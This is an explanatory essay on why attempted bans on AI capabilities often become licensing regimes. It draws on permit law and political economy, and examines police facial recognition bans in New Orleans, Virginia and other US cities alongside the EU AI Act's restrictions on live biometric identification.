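# Why attempted bans on AI capabilities often end as licensing regimes

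## How a ban differs from a licence

An attempt to ban an AI capability seeks to forbid outright certain uses of artificial intelligence or the building of certain AI systems. Campaigners, legislators and diplomats have tried to ban police facial recognition, weapons that select their own targets, and the training of ever stronger models. Many of these attempts ended in rules that allow the activity once an authority approves it. The New Orleans city council, for example, banned police use of facial recognition in 2020. In July 2022, it voted to let the police use the technology to investigate 39 listed crimes (Insurance Journal, 2022). The New Orleans Police Department's *Use of Facial Recognition for Criminal Investigations* (2022), a policy that took effect that October, requires a police supervisor to approve each use.

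### The terms

A ban, or prohibition, forbids an activity and gives no official a general power to allow it. A moratorium, or pause, is a ban that ends on a set date or once somebody shows that a restart condition has been met. A licensing regime forbids an activity unless a named authority, such as a court, an agency or a senior official, has approved it beforehand.

Real rules usually combine a ban or a licence with narrower measures. The different parts are easier to tell apart in a hypothetical law, such as one that forbids a city's police to use facial recognition.

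- If the law lists the search for missing children as a purpose to which the ban does not apply, it contains an exception. An officer looking for a missing child may run a search without asking anyone.
- If the law defines "police" so that officers on a federal task force fall outside the word, it contains an exclusion from scope. Nothing in the law reaches those officers, including any duty to keep records.
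- If the law requires a judge's approval for every search but lets the police chief set that requirement aside in an emergency, the chief has a power of waiver.
- If the council gives up on forbidding anything and requires the department to publish how often it searches and how often the matches are wrong, it has passed a transparency law. The AI version requires developers to publish or report safety information, and they need nobody's approval before they act.

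Politicians and newspapers use "ban" and "licence" loosely, and many rules called bans are licensing regimes. A rule is a ban only if no one has a general power to permit what it prohibits.

### A ban with a power to permit

Legally, a ban and a licensing regime both prohibit everyone from doing something, but a licensing regime also names who may lift the prohibition and on what terms. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) defines a regulatory permit as an agency's "granting of permission to do that which would otherwise be statutorily prohibited". Under this definition, a statute must give the agency the power, the agency must have some discretion in using it, and courts must be able to review what it does. A judge who approves police searches one at a time also lifts a prohibition case by case, but falls outside the definition because a court is not an agency.

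Biber and Ruhl place permits on a spectrum between exemption, where nobody needs permission, and prohibition, where nobody can get it. With a *specific permit*, the applicant submits a file, the agency studies the case, the two sides may negotiate terms, and the activity stays illegal until the agency approves it. With a *general permit*, the agency approves a whole category of activity in advance, and anyone who fits the category may go ahead until the agency withdraws the approval. Some general permits require a notice of intent, in which the applicant tells the agency what it plans and then proceeds unless the agency steps in. Others require no notice, and Biber and Ruhl concede that these are more or less exemptions in practice.

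So we can infer little about how strict a new rule is from the fact that a permit system has replaced a ban. Biber and Ruhl recommend specific permits where the risk of harm is high and cases differ widely, and general permits where risk and variation are both low. One reason they list for departing from that default is political, since a light permit provokes less resistance than a heavy one. They distrust this reason on its own, because resistance can push an agency into general permits that in effect lower the standard the law was supposed to uphold.

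German administrative law separates bans from licences more clearly than the American spectrum does. Its general doctrine is the *Verbot mit Erlaubnisvorbehalt*, a ban with permission reserved, of which German lawyers distinguish two forms. Frank Schreiber's *Das Regelungsmodell der Genehmigung im integrierten Umweltschutz* is a book-length treatment of the doctrine in environmental permitting.

In a preventive ban with reserved permission, the legislature forbids an activity only so that an authority can check each case before it starts. It has no objection to the activity itself. Building a house is the textbook example. An owner whose plans comply with the building rules has a right to the permit and can sue for it.

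In a repressive ban with reserved exemption, the legislature considers the activity generally harmful and wants to prevent it, but allows exemptions in unusual cases. Building inside a nature reserve, for example, requires such an exemption. An applicant who meets the conditions does not normally have a right to one. The authority has discretion, and a court will check only whether it used that discretion properly.

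A repressive ban with exemptions and a preventive ban can look almost identical on paper, since each forbids an activity, names an authority and lists conditions. They differ in what the legislature expects to happen most of the time. Under a repressive ban, it expects the activity to stay forbidden in most cases, so people who wanted a ban have kept most of what they asked for. Under a preventive ban, which is in effect a licence, it expects the activity to be normal and the authority to check that applicants meet the conditions.

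A ban can therefore become a licence with very little change to the law. A legislature can keep the full text of the prohibition and add a clause about who may grant permission, without repealing anything or announcing that the ban was a mistake.

Statutes that forbid an activity unless an agency permits it are so common that lawyers rarely discuss them. Local, state and federal agencies in the United States issue millions of permits, as Biber and Ruhl point out in The Regulatory Review's *The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State*. Richard Epstein did object in the 1990s, calling the power to forbid by statute and permit by discretion a "racket" that invites administrative abuse. In the original, longer version of their article, Biber and Ruhl (2014) accept that the power is vast and open to abuse, but they think Epstein was attacking a caricature, in part because general permits leave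 officials much less room to extract concessions from individual applicants.

### Four questions for comparing two rules

Because the labels "ban" and "licence" are unreliable, it helps to ask the same questions about every rule: what happens if nobody decides, who decides, what the applicant must show, and whether the authority can withdraw its approval.

Agencies run short of staff and committees deadlock, so the default often settles whether an activity is allowed. If nobody decides, the activity stays prohibited under a ban or a specific permit but can go ahead under a general permit or a notice of intent. A moratorium with a fixed end date lapses unless somebody acts to renew it, while one with a restart condition continues until somebody shows that the condition holds. Two moratoriums that look equally firm at the start can therefore differ in whether supporters must work to keep them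 or opponents must work to end them. Some licensing laws also treat an application as approved if the authority misses a deadline.

The approver may be a legislature, a judge, an independent agency, or a senior person inside the organisation that wants to act. Other things being equal, a supervisor who shares the applicant's goals and deadlines is a weaker check than an outsider, though the supervisor may understand the technology better. Who else gets a hearing also matters. Biber and Ruhl note that specific permits tend to come with public participation and closer review by courts. Under general permits, the public may never learn that a project is going ahead.

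Licensing regimes differ in what an applicant must show. Some require only a form and a stated purpose, while others require proof that the activity is safe, so that uncertainty counts against approval. Officials may also apply a presumption of denial, refusing applications unless there is a strong reason to grant them. This brings a licensing regime close to a ban for as long as the policy lasts. Vague standards deserve some suspicion because they leave the decision to whoever applies them, and that person can change.

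Biber and Ruhl describe how much an authority's power to withdraw approval depends on drafting. To revoke a general permit under one part of the American Clean Water Act, the agency must hold a public hearing. Other permits under the same act expire after five years, so the agency can end them by letting them lapse. The agency also needs to know who is using a permit, and it has no list of users if it issued a general permit with no reporting duty. An exemption written into a statute is even harder to undo, because the agency cannot bring a single troubling project back under regulation. If the activity has lasting effects, such as a chemical left in the groundwater, withdrawing approval may come too late to help much.

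### Who organises, and why

The four questions describe a rule, while three ideas from political economy help explain how a legislature came to choose it.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups usually do not act together to further a common interest, and he summarised the argument in *collective action*, an entry in the 2008 New Palgrave dictionary of economics. Suppose a rule is worth *V* in total to a group of *n* identical members, and lobbying for it costs *C*. A single member who pays for the lobbying bears all of *C* but receives only *V/n*, because the others benefit whether or not they helped. Acting alone makes sense only if *V/n* is greater than *C*. If the rule is worth $100 million and the lobbying costs $1 million, either of two equal firms would gain $50 million and would gladly pay the whole bill. If the same total is split among a million consumers,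 each has $100 at stake, and none will spend $1 million to protect it. Few will make even a small contribution, since one contribution will almost certainly not change the result.

According to Olson, small groups can organise by bargaining among themselves until they share the cost. Large groups can organise if they have "selective incentives", which are rewards or penalties that each individual receives depending on whether they contribute. Unions that make membership a condition of employment have these incentives, as do professional bodies that offer members journals and referrals, but consumers, taxpayers and the unemployed mostly do not. When stakes within a group are unequal, the member with the most to gain may pay for everything while the rest benefit for free, so one very large firm can be enough.

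Olson's theory explains social movements less well. In *Paradox of Group Size*, the sociologist Pamela Oliver points out that women and African Americans have produced far larger movements in the United States than small constituencies have. She attributes this to large groups having more resources and more possible contributors. A demonstration needs some minimum number of committed people, and a large population is more likely to contain them. Olson's theory is perhaps best read as a claim about how long a group can sustain its effort. A large public can turn out for a vote or a march, but it has more trouble paying someone to attend every drafting session for the next five years.

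In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler, another economist, applied this reasoning to regulation and proposed that, as a rule, it is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Politicians need votes and money. An industry that stands to gain a lot will supply both, while voters who each lose a little will not find it worth their time to learn about the issue. ProMarket (2021), an economics publication, traces the point about compact producer groups directly to Olson.

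Stigler argued that industries often seek rules rather than cash because a subsidy would attract new firms to share it, whereas control over entry keeps them out. His most striking evidence came from American trucking. From 1944 to 1959 the federal regulator received roughly 43,000 new applications to operate interstate motor carriers, while the number of carriers in operation fell from 21,044 to 15,923, even though the volume of freight grew immensely. His statistical tests on occupational licensing were much weaker, as he acknowledged, and more than half of the coefficients were not significant. They still suggest that concentrated support can speed up a rule and that concentrated opposition can delay it, since veterinarians, whose customers are livestock farmers with good reason to resist higher fees, got licensing later in states with more livestock.

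The economist Sam Peltzman, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), thinks Stigler's theory fits trucking regulation and occupational licences but does not easily explain the health, safety and environmental regulation that was spreading as Stigler wrote. Industries fought much of that regulation and lost.

Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, offered an explanation for such cases in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). The title refers to two groups that supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they shut down the competition for a day. The two groups did not need to meet or like each other. The Baptists supplied a public justification that no bootlegger could have offered. In *Bootleggers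 and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle added that the bootleggers could also count on the Baptists to monitor enforcement.

The 1999 article describes more carefully where the alliance holds. Both groups wanted to stop legal Sunday sales, but a rule against *drinking* on Sundays would have lost the bootleggers' support at once. Commercial allies care about the details of a rule, while moral campaigners may care mainly about its principle. Yandle's main example is a 1977 American clean air law that required expensive scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, including plants that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of dirty eastern coal, because the law removed their competitors' advantage.

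One weakness of the theory is that it is easy to confirm. Yandle writes that once you know the pattern, you see bootleggers and Baptists everywhere. Almost any rule benefits some business, so showing that the business helped bring the rule about requires separate evidence, such as lobbying records or a clause that makes sense only as a favour.

The third idea is that permits favour incumbents, the firms already in a market when a rule is introduced. Biber and Ruhl explain that permits are barriers to entry even when nobody designs them that way. Much of the cost of an application is fixed, so it burdens small applicants most, and a firm that has been through the process once finds renewal far easier. In Yandle's example, drug companies with approved products benefit when consumer groups demand that the regulator be cautious about approving new ones.

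A full ban closes incumbents' business along with everyone else's. An incumbent facing a serious campaign for a ban therefore has a reason to propose a licence instead, and may even prefer a licence to no rule at all. But Stigler noted that regulation brings delay and lets outsiders into an industry's decisions, and a licensing authority can refuse an incumbent too. A firm may also support licensing because it believes the activity is dangerous. Its public statements will be the same in either case, so the text of the rule is better evidence of its motive than its endorsement. The signs Yandle suggests looking for include grandfather clauses, which spare existing operators from new requirements, and standards that are stricter for new firms than for existing ones.

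## Police facial recognition bans in American cities and states

American city councils and state legislatures have passed more than twenty bans on police facial recognition since 2019, enough to study how often such bans weaken as well as why. The software compares a face in a photograph, usually a still from a security camera, with a database of mugshots, driving licence photos or pictures copied from the internet, and returns a list of similar faces. Police generally treat a match as a lead rather than court evidence, so many defendants never learn that a search led officers to them.

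### The wave of bans

San Francisco became the first American city to ban facial recognition in May 2019. Its ordinance bound every city department but mostly affected the police. Fortune (2019) reported that Aaron Peskin, the city supervisor who sponsored the ordinance, already expected the city to amend it as policy evolved.

Many of the later bans grew out of the protests over the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer in May 2020. A month later, the New York Times described the first known false arrest linked to facial recognition, of a Black man in Detroit. Austin passed its ban the same month, in a resolution that also restricted chokeholds and tear gas. "The outcry was so great in that moment," Chris Harris of the Austin Justice Coalition told the Washington Post (MacMillan, 2024). Roughly 18 cities had banned police use by the end of 2020, and five more municipalities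 followed in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*.

Councils wrote these bans differently. Madison, Wisconsin, voted 17-2 for a ban that let police keep using the technology in human trafficking cases, as The Daily Cardinal's *Madison City Council passes ban on facial recognition technology* (2020) reported. Portland, Oregon, also barred private businesses from using it in places open to the public, such as restaurants, which prompted industry lobbying. Amazon spent $12,000 lobbying the city, which it had never lobbied before, and the Portland Business Alliance asked for exemptions for airlines, banks, hotels, retailers, concert venues and amusement parks. The council exempted only uses that other laws require, according to The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021), a review of 17 bans.

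### New Orleans

For years the New Orleans police denied using facial recognition, but in late 2020 The Lens, a local news site, reported that they had been getting searches through the FBI and the Louisiana State Police. A month later the council voted 6-1 for a ban (The Lens, *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*, 2020). No city official could "obtain, retain, possess, access, sell, or use" the technology or information derived from it. The ordinance also banned predictive policing, cell-site simulators (which imitate phone towers to intercept calls) and software that tracks people by traits such as clothing. A later clause let the city use facial recognition evidence that it had not produced, requested or known about in advance.

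An earlier draft of the New Orleans ordinance would have applied approval and reporting rules to the city's entire surveillance system. The council cut those rules and kept the bans, so the city began by choosing a prohibition over a licensing scheme.

Supporters did not agree on how long the ban should last. The police superintendent, Shaun Ferguson, asked the council to wait while the department wrote a policy. Council members Jason Williams and Helena Moreno replied that the city should ban the technology until it had a comprehensive policy, or until the software became more reliable. They were arguing for a moratorium, but the ordinance set no end date or conditions for lifting the ban. Marvin Arnold of Eye on Surveillance, a local group that had worked on the original draft, thought that waiting for better software would not address the main problem.

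When the council passed the ban, murders in New Orleans were at their lowest in decades. In the first half of 2022 the city had 145, more per head than any other American city. Mayor LaToya Cantrell, the police and several civic and business groups pressed the council to lift the ban. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC 2022) joined a coalition led by the digital rights group Fight for the Future in asking the council to keep it, arguing that nobody had shown any effect on crime. Council member Eugene Green first proposed lifting the bans on all four technologies. He withdrew that bill in June and later introduced a narrower one, which listed the crimes that would justify a search and kept the bans on predictive policing and trait tracking.

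The council passed Green's bill 4-2 on July 21. At the meeting, police sergeant David Barnes conceded that he had no figures on how often the department had used the technology before the ban or what the results were, according to Myers in *New Orleans reinstates police use of facial recognition, reversing earlier ban*. Governing's *New Orleans City Council Regulates Facial Recognition* reports that an amendment requiring a judge's approval for each search failed on a tie, with Moreno absent because of COVID symptoms.

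Insurance Journal nevertheless reported that police would need a judge's approval, and accounts of the case still repeat the claim. Two weeks later, Moreno and the two members who had voted no, JP Morrell and Lesli Harris, tried again to require a judge's approval, but they dropped the clause hours before the meeting because the criminal court judges objected. According to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022), the court's administrator complained that nobody had given the judges a presentation on how the technology worked. The council passed the rest of the ordinance 6-0, requiring quarterly reports and forbidding searches in investigations of abortion or consensual sex. Approval stayed inside the police department, partly because the judges did not want the job.

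An investigator must now exhaust other means of identifying a suspect before asking a supervisor, who checks for reasonable suspicion. Analysts at a state fusion centre, an office where police agencies pool data, then run the search, and several of them must agree on a match. Biometric Update reported that police made 15 requests between October 2022 and July 2023, which led to 13 searches. One request failed because the crime was not on the permitted list. Five searches produced a possible identity, but two of those were bad matches, and police arrested nobody as a result. Judging by these figures, the new rule seems strict but not very useful.

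But officers also received facial recognition alerts from Project NOLA, a private non-profit run by a former police officer, Bryan Lagarde. It operates about 5,000 cameras in the city, some 200 of them with facial recognition. It compared the faces of passers-by with a watch list and sent officers live alerts when it found a match. The 2022 ordinance banned this kind of surveillance outright. At least 34 arrests followed such alerts, and none of them appeared in the quarterly reports to the council, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real time facial recognition legislation*.

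Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused the alerts in April 2025, as the Washington Post was exposing the programme, and then asked the council to loosen the rules (Axios, *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*, 2025). A new bill, Ordinance 35,137, would have legalised live recognition. Agaro (2025) argued against it for EPIC in *Project Dystopia*, and the Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm Calls on New Orleans City Council* (2025) said it infringed the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional limit on searches. The council postponed its decision that September and eventually declined to pass the bill.

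Live recognition seems to have carried on anyway. In *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, Stanley (2026) writes for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) that the programme is still operating. Stanley cites emails in which officers sent Lagarde photos of suspects as late as November 2025, seven months into the supposed pause, and infers that the practice continued into 2026, but acknowledges having no proof. The department dismissed a privacy researcher's complaints against the officers, saying that asking Project NOLA for a search was not a "use" of facial recognition.

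### Virginia

Virginia's 2021 law barred local and campus police from buying or using facial recognition unless the state legislature expressly authorised it. The law did not cover the state police. It was already formally a licensing regime, with the legislature as the licensing authority, but in practice it was close to a ban. A legislature can always pass a new statute to permit what an earlier one prohibited, so the authorisation clause gave police departments little that they would have lacked under a plain ban.

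The legislature replaced the law within a year. Since July 1, 2022, police have been able to use the software to identify anyone they reasonably suspect of a crime, as well as witnesses, victims and bodies. The software must have scored at least 98 percent in a test by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, with minimal variation across demographic groups. Live surveillance remains illegal, a match cannot serve as probable cause for a warrant, and misuse can be a misdemeanour. No judge or outside agency approves individual searches. This is close to what Biber and Ruhl call a general permit, with an added accuracy requirement for the software.

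Vendors were much more involved in this change than in the one in New Orleans. Clearview AI, which has a database of billions of images taken from social media and other websites, hired six lobbyists, according to Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned*. State Senator Scott Surovell told Reuters that developers had limited input into the 2021 law and that their lobbyists came prepared in 2022 (Carrier Management, 2022). Lashrecse Aird, who led the effort for the 2021 law, told the same reporter that the companies wanted a model for defeating bans across the country.

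The text of the law partly supports Aird. The Security Industry Association, a trade group, defended the new rules in *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022), which puts the overall accuracy of leading products at 98 to 99 percent. A 98 percent threshold would therefore not burden established vendors but could keep out weaker rivals. The threshold may also simply be sensible. A better reason to doubt it is that NIST does not test software on a particular department's own photographs. Washington State requires agencies to run their own tests "in operational conditions" before using the software. In 2022 the General Services Administration, which oversees federal contractors, reported that in its own tests major tools had disproportionately failed to match African Americans.

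### How many bans survived

New Orleans and Virginia get most of the attention because they reversed their bans. The Security Industry Association, which has an interest in publicising reversals, counted 21 cities or counties in 11 states, plus Vermont, that had voted to ban police use as of May 2024. The count does not subtract repeals. New bans became rare after 2021 but did not stop. Biometric Update's *The politics of facial recognition in the US still swings like pendulum* reported that Anchorage, Alaska, passed a near-total ban on government use in April 2023. Tonski (2026) lists a ban on biometric surveillance by the council of Syracuse, New York, in March 2026.

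New Orleans is the only city that has clearly repealed its ban. San Francisco loosened its ban in March 2024, when voters approved a measure that lets police fly drones equipped with facial recognition, according to SFist's *SFPD skirting SF's facial recognition ban by just farming requests out* (2024). About twenty local bans appear to remain law, and perhaps one in ten cities has formally weakened its ban, though this count could miss an unpublicized repeal in a small town.

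States have a worse record, with three of the five bans described here weakened or gone. Vermont had a nearly complete ban but added an exception in 2021 for investigations of child sex crimes. Virginia replaced its law. California banned facial recognition on police body cameras in 2019, but state senators had added an expiry date, and the ban lapsed in January 2023. Supporters had tried to make it permanent amid news reports of rising retail theft, but law enforcement resisted. Oregon and New Hampshire have kept similar body camera bans, according to *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (Laperruque, 2025).

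Some states where legislators rejected a ban now regulate police use instead. A Colorado House committee voted down a ban 12-0 after testimony from state agencies, sheriffs and police chiefs, and the Montana House also rejected one, according to an industry analysis in SDM. Colorado requires testing and notice to defendants, and in 2023 Montana became the first state to require a warrant. In Massachusetts, Governor Charlie Baker insisted on exceptions before signing a statewide restriction. Laperruque counted 15 states with some limit on police use by the end of 2024. Four of them required a warrant, a court order or probable cause, and six limited searches to serious crimes.

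Whether bans "often" end as licensing therefore depends on which bans are counted. City bans that pass mostly remain bans, but most state attempts to prohibit police use have produced conditions on it. Legislators have been least willing to permit live recognition, which the European Union also treats more strictly than searches of old footage. New Orleans and Virginia kept it illegal when they gave up their broader bans, and Agaro lists Maryland, Montana, Utah, Maine and Vermont as also barring its indiscriminate use. Utah's law is weaker than that list implies, since Laperruque points out that an exemption for threats of violent felony appears to allow crowd scanning in some cases.

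### Searches through other agencies

A city ban may survive partly because it restricts the police less than it seems to. Officials in six of the 17 cities that The Markup reviewed said their police could still receive facial recognition results from outside sources. Pittsburgh's ordinance exempts databases and technology that "another government entity" operates, and the ordinances in Boston, Madison and Alameda, California, have similar wording. Ricky Burgess, a Pittsburgh council member, told colleagues that their bill was "simply for window dressing" because the city's police were already running searches through the state of Pennsylvania.

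Some of these gaps are in the law, and others come from how police interpret it. The police chief of Northampton, Massachusetts, said the department could use facial recognition results from other agencies and businesses. Chad Marlow of the ACLU replied that the city's ban forbids spending any resources on facial recognition, including staff time, and has no exceptions.

Cities can draft tighter bans by prohibiting the use of information derived from the technology as well as the technology itself, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, advises. Otherwise, employees could ask someone else to run the search. Minneapolis wrote its ban this way. Its police had used the county sheriff's system 237 times in five years, according to Biometric Update's *Minneapolis passes restrictions on facial recognition use by local police*, so a ban on ownership alone would have changed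 very little.

Austin also banned "information obtained" from facial recognition, though the city manager can approve exceptions for imminent danger. Its officers got around the ban by email. MacMillan found that they had received the results of at least 13 searches from police in Leander, a suburb with a Clearview subscription, and had explicitly asked for at least six of them between May 2022 and January 2024. Austin's robbery unit had referred one detective to the Leander officer who ran most of the searches. Some searches appeared to produce matches, and prosecutors charged at least two of the men in the photographs. The department said that it had authorised none of this.

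San Francisco's police asked outside agencies for at least five facial recognition searches after the ban took effect, and none produced a match. A department spokesman agreed that the requests broke the ordinance, but the department faced no consequences from the city. The requests came to light because the police must report each year on how they use surveillance technology. Chesa Boudin, a former San Francisco district attorney, suspects that officers more often send a suspect's picture to neighbouring forces and wait for someone to run a search unasked, which is harder to trace. The department calls this a conspiracy theory. Mike Sena, who directs the regional intelligence centre, told The Markup that its analysts run a facial recognition search whenever they receive an identification request.

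The bans in Austin and San Francisco probably reduced police use of facial recognition. The two cities had eighteen known searches between them over several years, whereas Minneapolis police averaged almost fifty a year before their ban. That count is a minimum, because it relies on leaked emails and self-reporting.

### Crime, wrongful arrests and the case for rules

Police and mayors argued for repeal by saying that bans lead to deaths. The most direct test is *Facing the Facts* (Taliaferro, 2025), an undergraduate thesis on eight Massachusetts municipalities that passed bans between June 2019 and December 2021. It compares the change in crime in places with a ban against the change over the same period in places without one (a difference-in-differences design). Most types of crime showed no statistically significant effect. The exceptions were property destruction, which rose after bans,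 and motor vehicle theft, which fell. There is no obvious reason for a ban to reduce car theft, and anyone who tests many types of crime should expect a few significant results by chance. The design also cannot show whether a ban had little effect because it was harmless or because police could get around it. Boston, Northampton and Easthampton are all on the Markup's list of places where police could still get facial recognition results from outside.

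By contrast, *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025) links police adoption of facial recognition to lower rates of homicide and felony violence, with no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent offences. It follows 268 cities from 1997 to 2020, using differences in when their police adopted the technology. Early adopters saw larger reductions. The sample is far larger, but the study examines adoption of the technology, and departments may also have bought cameras and changed tactics in the same years. The method controls for fixed differences between cities and for nationwide trends, but not for such changes within a city.

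Neither study estimates how many wrongful arrests a ban prevents. MacMillan counted at least seven people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition search, six of them Black. The figure comes from lawsuits, so it leaves out anyone who never sued or never learned of the search. Randal Reid of Georgia, whose case Agaro describes, spent nearly a week in jail after a mistaken match in a Louisiana case, though he had never been to Louisiana.

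The best argument for replacing bans with rules comes from individual cases in which a search would clearly have helped. The Security Industry Association cites testimony from Sergeant Barnes about a suspected serial rapist in New Orleans. Detectives had the man's picture, but the ban kept them from running a facial recognition search on it. They identified him much later from DNA, after another abduction and rape. The association also cites a Northern Virginia case in which an eyewitness placed a man at a gang assault, and a facial recognition search helped show that he had been in jail elsewhere at the time. A trade group chose these examples, and they don't show how common such cases are, but they do show that a complete ban can also harm people, including innocent suspects.

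Civil liberties lawyers make a version of the argument independently of vendors. Laperruque, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, wants a warrant requirement to be the basis of facial recognition law. Police mostly find the technology useful when they have a picture of an unknown person committing a crime. That picture is probable cause, so a judge can approve the search quickly. The judge should refuse if the picture only shows someone at a protest or entering a mosque. If this is right, a warrant rule would keep most of the benefit and block most of the abuse that worries supporters of a ban. The rule needs judges who are willing to review the requests, which New Orleans did not have in 2022.

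The New Orleans case does not support another argument for rules, that a lawful route gives officers less reason to email a friend in the next town for a search. From October 2022, New Orleans officers could legally request searches without a judge's approval, but some still turned to Project NOLA, which was faster and kept their searches out of the reports to the council. Arnold and other opponents of repeal had said in 2020 that the underlying problem was that the department concealed what it did. A licence depends on honest applications and records at least as much as a ban does, and the council's best means of checking them after 2022 was the quarterly reports that the police wrote themselves.

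## The European Union's ban on live facial recognition

American councils mostly banned facial recognition before arguing about exceptions, whereas European Union lawmakers settled the exceptions before their ban took effect. Since February 2, 2025, the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies in all 27 member states, has prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public places. However, a court or another independent authority can approve its use for purposes listed in the act.

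The Act's term for the technology is real-time remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database as cameras film them. Under the definitions in the adopted text, published by the Council of the EU, a short delay still counts as real-time, so police cannot avoid the rule by waiting a few minutes. The ban covers any physical place open to an indefinite number of people, including privately owned ones such as shopping centres.

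### From the 2021 proposal to the 2023 deal

The European Commission drafts EU laws. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then amend the draft and must agree on a final text. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note that Spain circulated while chairing the Council that October, shows how much the three institutions' positions differed.

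The Commission's proposal of April 2021 was already a ban with exceptions. It would have let police seek approval to look for victims of any crime, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in any of the 32 crimes on the list for the European Arrest Warrant, under which member states hand suspects over to each other. In December 2022 the national governments unanimously adopted a looser version, which added threats to health and critical infrastructure as grounds for use, dropped the condition that a threat be imminent, and exempted national security. Parliament, by contrast, voted on June 14, 2023, to prohibit live identification in public places without exceptions.

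The full ban was therefore only Parliament's negotiating position, and it lasted about six months. Spain proposed a trade in which Parliament would accept exceptions to the ban, though narrower ones than the Commission's and with more safeguards. In return, the governments would accept some of the extra prohibitions Parliament wanted. The rest would become "high-risk" uses, which are legal but come with duties such as human oversight and record-keeping. By November, Parliament was seriously considering the trade, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*. The final talks began on December 6. An official who was present told Investigate Europe, a group of investigative journalists, that negotiators turned to the prohibitions only at 6 a.m., after a night of talks on other subjects. They reached a deal on December 8.

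| | Commission, April 2021 | Spain's compromise, October 2023 | Final Article 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding victims | Victims of any crime | Victims of abduction, trafficking, or sexual exploitation of women and children | Victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and any missing person |
| Preventing harm | Specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or safety, or of a terrorist attack | The same, with a limited provision for critical infrastructure | Specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or safety; present or foreseeable terrorist threat |
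| Finding suspects | 32 crimes | 16 crimes | 16 crimes, if punishable by a maximum of at least four years |
| Who approves | Court or independent administrative authority | Possibly courts only | Court or independent administrative authority |

The two lists of 16 crimes differ slightly. Arson and "racism and xenophobia" were on Spain's list but not the final one, which has environmental crime and the hijacking of ships or aircraft instead.

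The European Parliament's announcement of the deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, described a requirement of "prior judicial authorisation" and an exception for a "specific and present" terrorist threat. The adopted text is looser on both points, because an administrative authority can also give approval and a foreseeable threat is enough. Either the wording loosened during final drafting or the announcement made the deal sound stricter than it was.

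### What governments lobbied for

Investigate Europe obtained more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors. In November 2022 the French representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later supported France. A year later France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary pushed to let police use live recognition for more crimes. France also warned that companies might move to places with weaker rights if the rules were too tight.

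Governments got the security exclusion but failed to lengthen the list of crimes, which ended up half as long as the Commission's. They also kept emotion recognition legal for police and border guards, although Parliament had wanted a ban to cover them.

In Virginia, much of the pressure to replace the ban came from vendors. In the EU, according to the minutes that Investigate Europe describes, it came mostly from governments whose own police would use the technology. These governments had an advantage that no company had in Virginia. They made up half of the EU's legislature, so Parliament could not pass any AI law without them.

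Parliament gave up the full ban in exchange for the shorter list of crimes and a mandatory assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. It also won new prohibitions, including one on building face databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet. That prohibition was a small concession for the governments, whose delegations had already indicated in a working group that they were open to it.

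### How police get approval

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, a law firm's annotated copy of the final text, sets out the full procedure. Police can use live recognition only if their member state has passed its own law allowing it, so the ban has no exceptions in a country without such a law. Each state chooses which of the purposes and crimes permitted by Article 5 to allow, if any, and must send its rules to the Commission within 30 days of adopting them.

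The European Commission's *List of criminal offences referred to in Article 5(1)* includes terrorism, murder, drug trafficking, armed robbery and sabotage, as well as membership of a criminal organisation involved in any of the other listed crimes. Police can use live facial recognition only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for.

Before using a system for the first time, a police force must assess its impact on fundamental rights. The assessment covers how often and for how long the force will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, the risks to them, who will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong. In similar cases the force may rely on an earlier assessment. It must also register the system in an EU database, although in an emergency it can start using the system before registering it.

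A court or an independent administrative authority must approve each police use of live facial recognition in advance. The police must give objective evidence or clear indications that the search is necessary and proportionate, and the approval must limit the time, place and people sought. The police must also notify the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which supervises AI systems. If a situation is too urgent to wait, they can start without approval as long as they request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.

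Suppose police are looking for a man they suspect of armed robbery, in a country whose law allows all of these purposes. An informant tells them he will take a train from the central station on Friday evening. Armed robbery is on the list, and in this country it carries up to ten years in prison. The force assessed and registered its system last year. On Thursday a detective asks a judge for permission to search the station's cameras for only this man's face from 5 to 11 p.m. on Friday.

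The judge should refuse if the police know where the man is staying and could arrest him there. The judge should also refuse a request to scan every station in the city for a month, because the search would go far beyond the tip. But this request is narrow, so the judge approves it and the force notifies the two supervisory authorities. On Friday evening the system flags a man on a platform. Officers cannot make a decision with legal consequences for him based on the match alone, so they stop him and check who he is. The system has also scanned the face of everyone else who walked past the cameras.

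If the tip arrives at 5 p.m. on Friday instead, the police can start scanning immediately and send the request on Saturday afternoon, after the operation is over. If the request is refused, the police must delete the match, but Article 5 does not settle whether an arrest made in the meantime would stand. When a search lasts only a few hours, the urgent procedure can replace prior approval with review after the fact.

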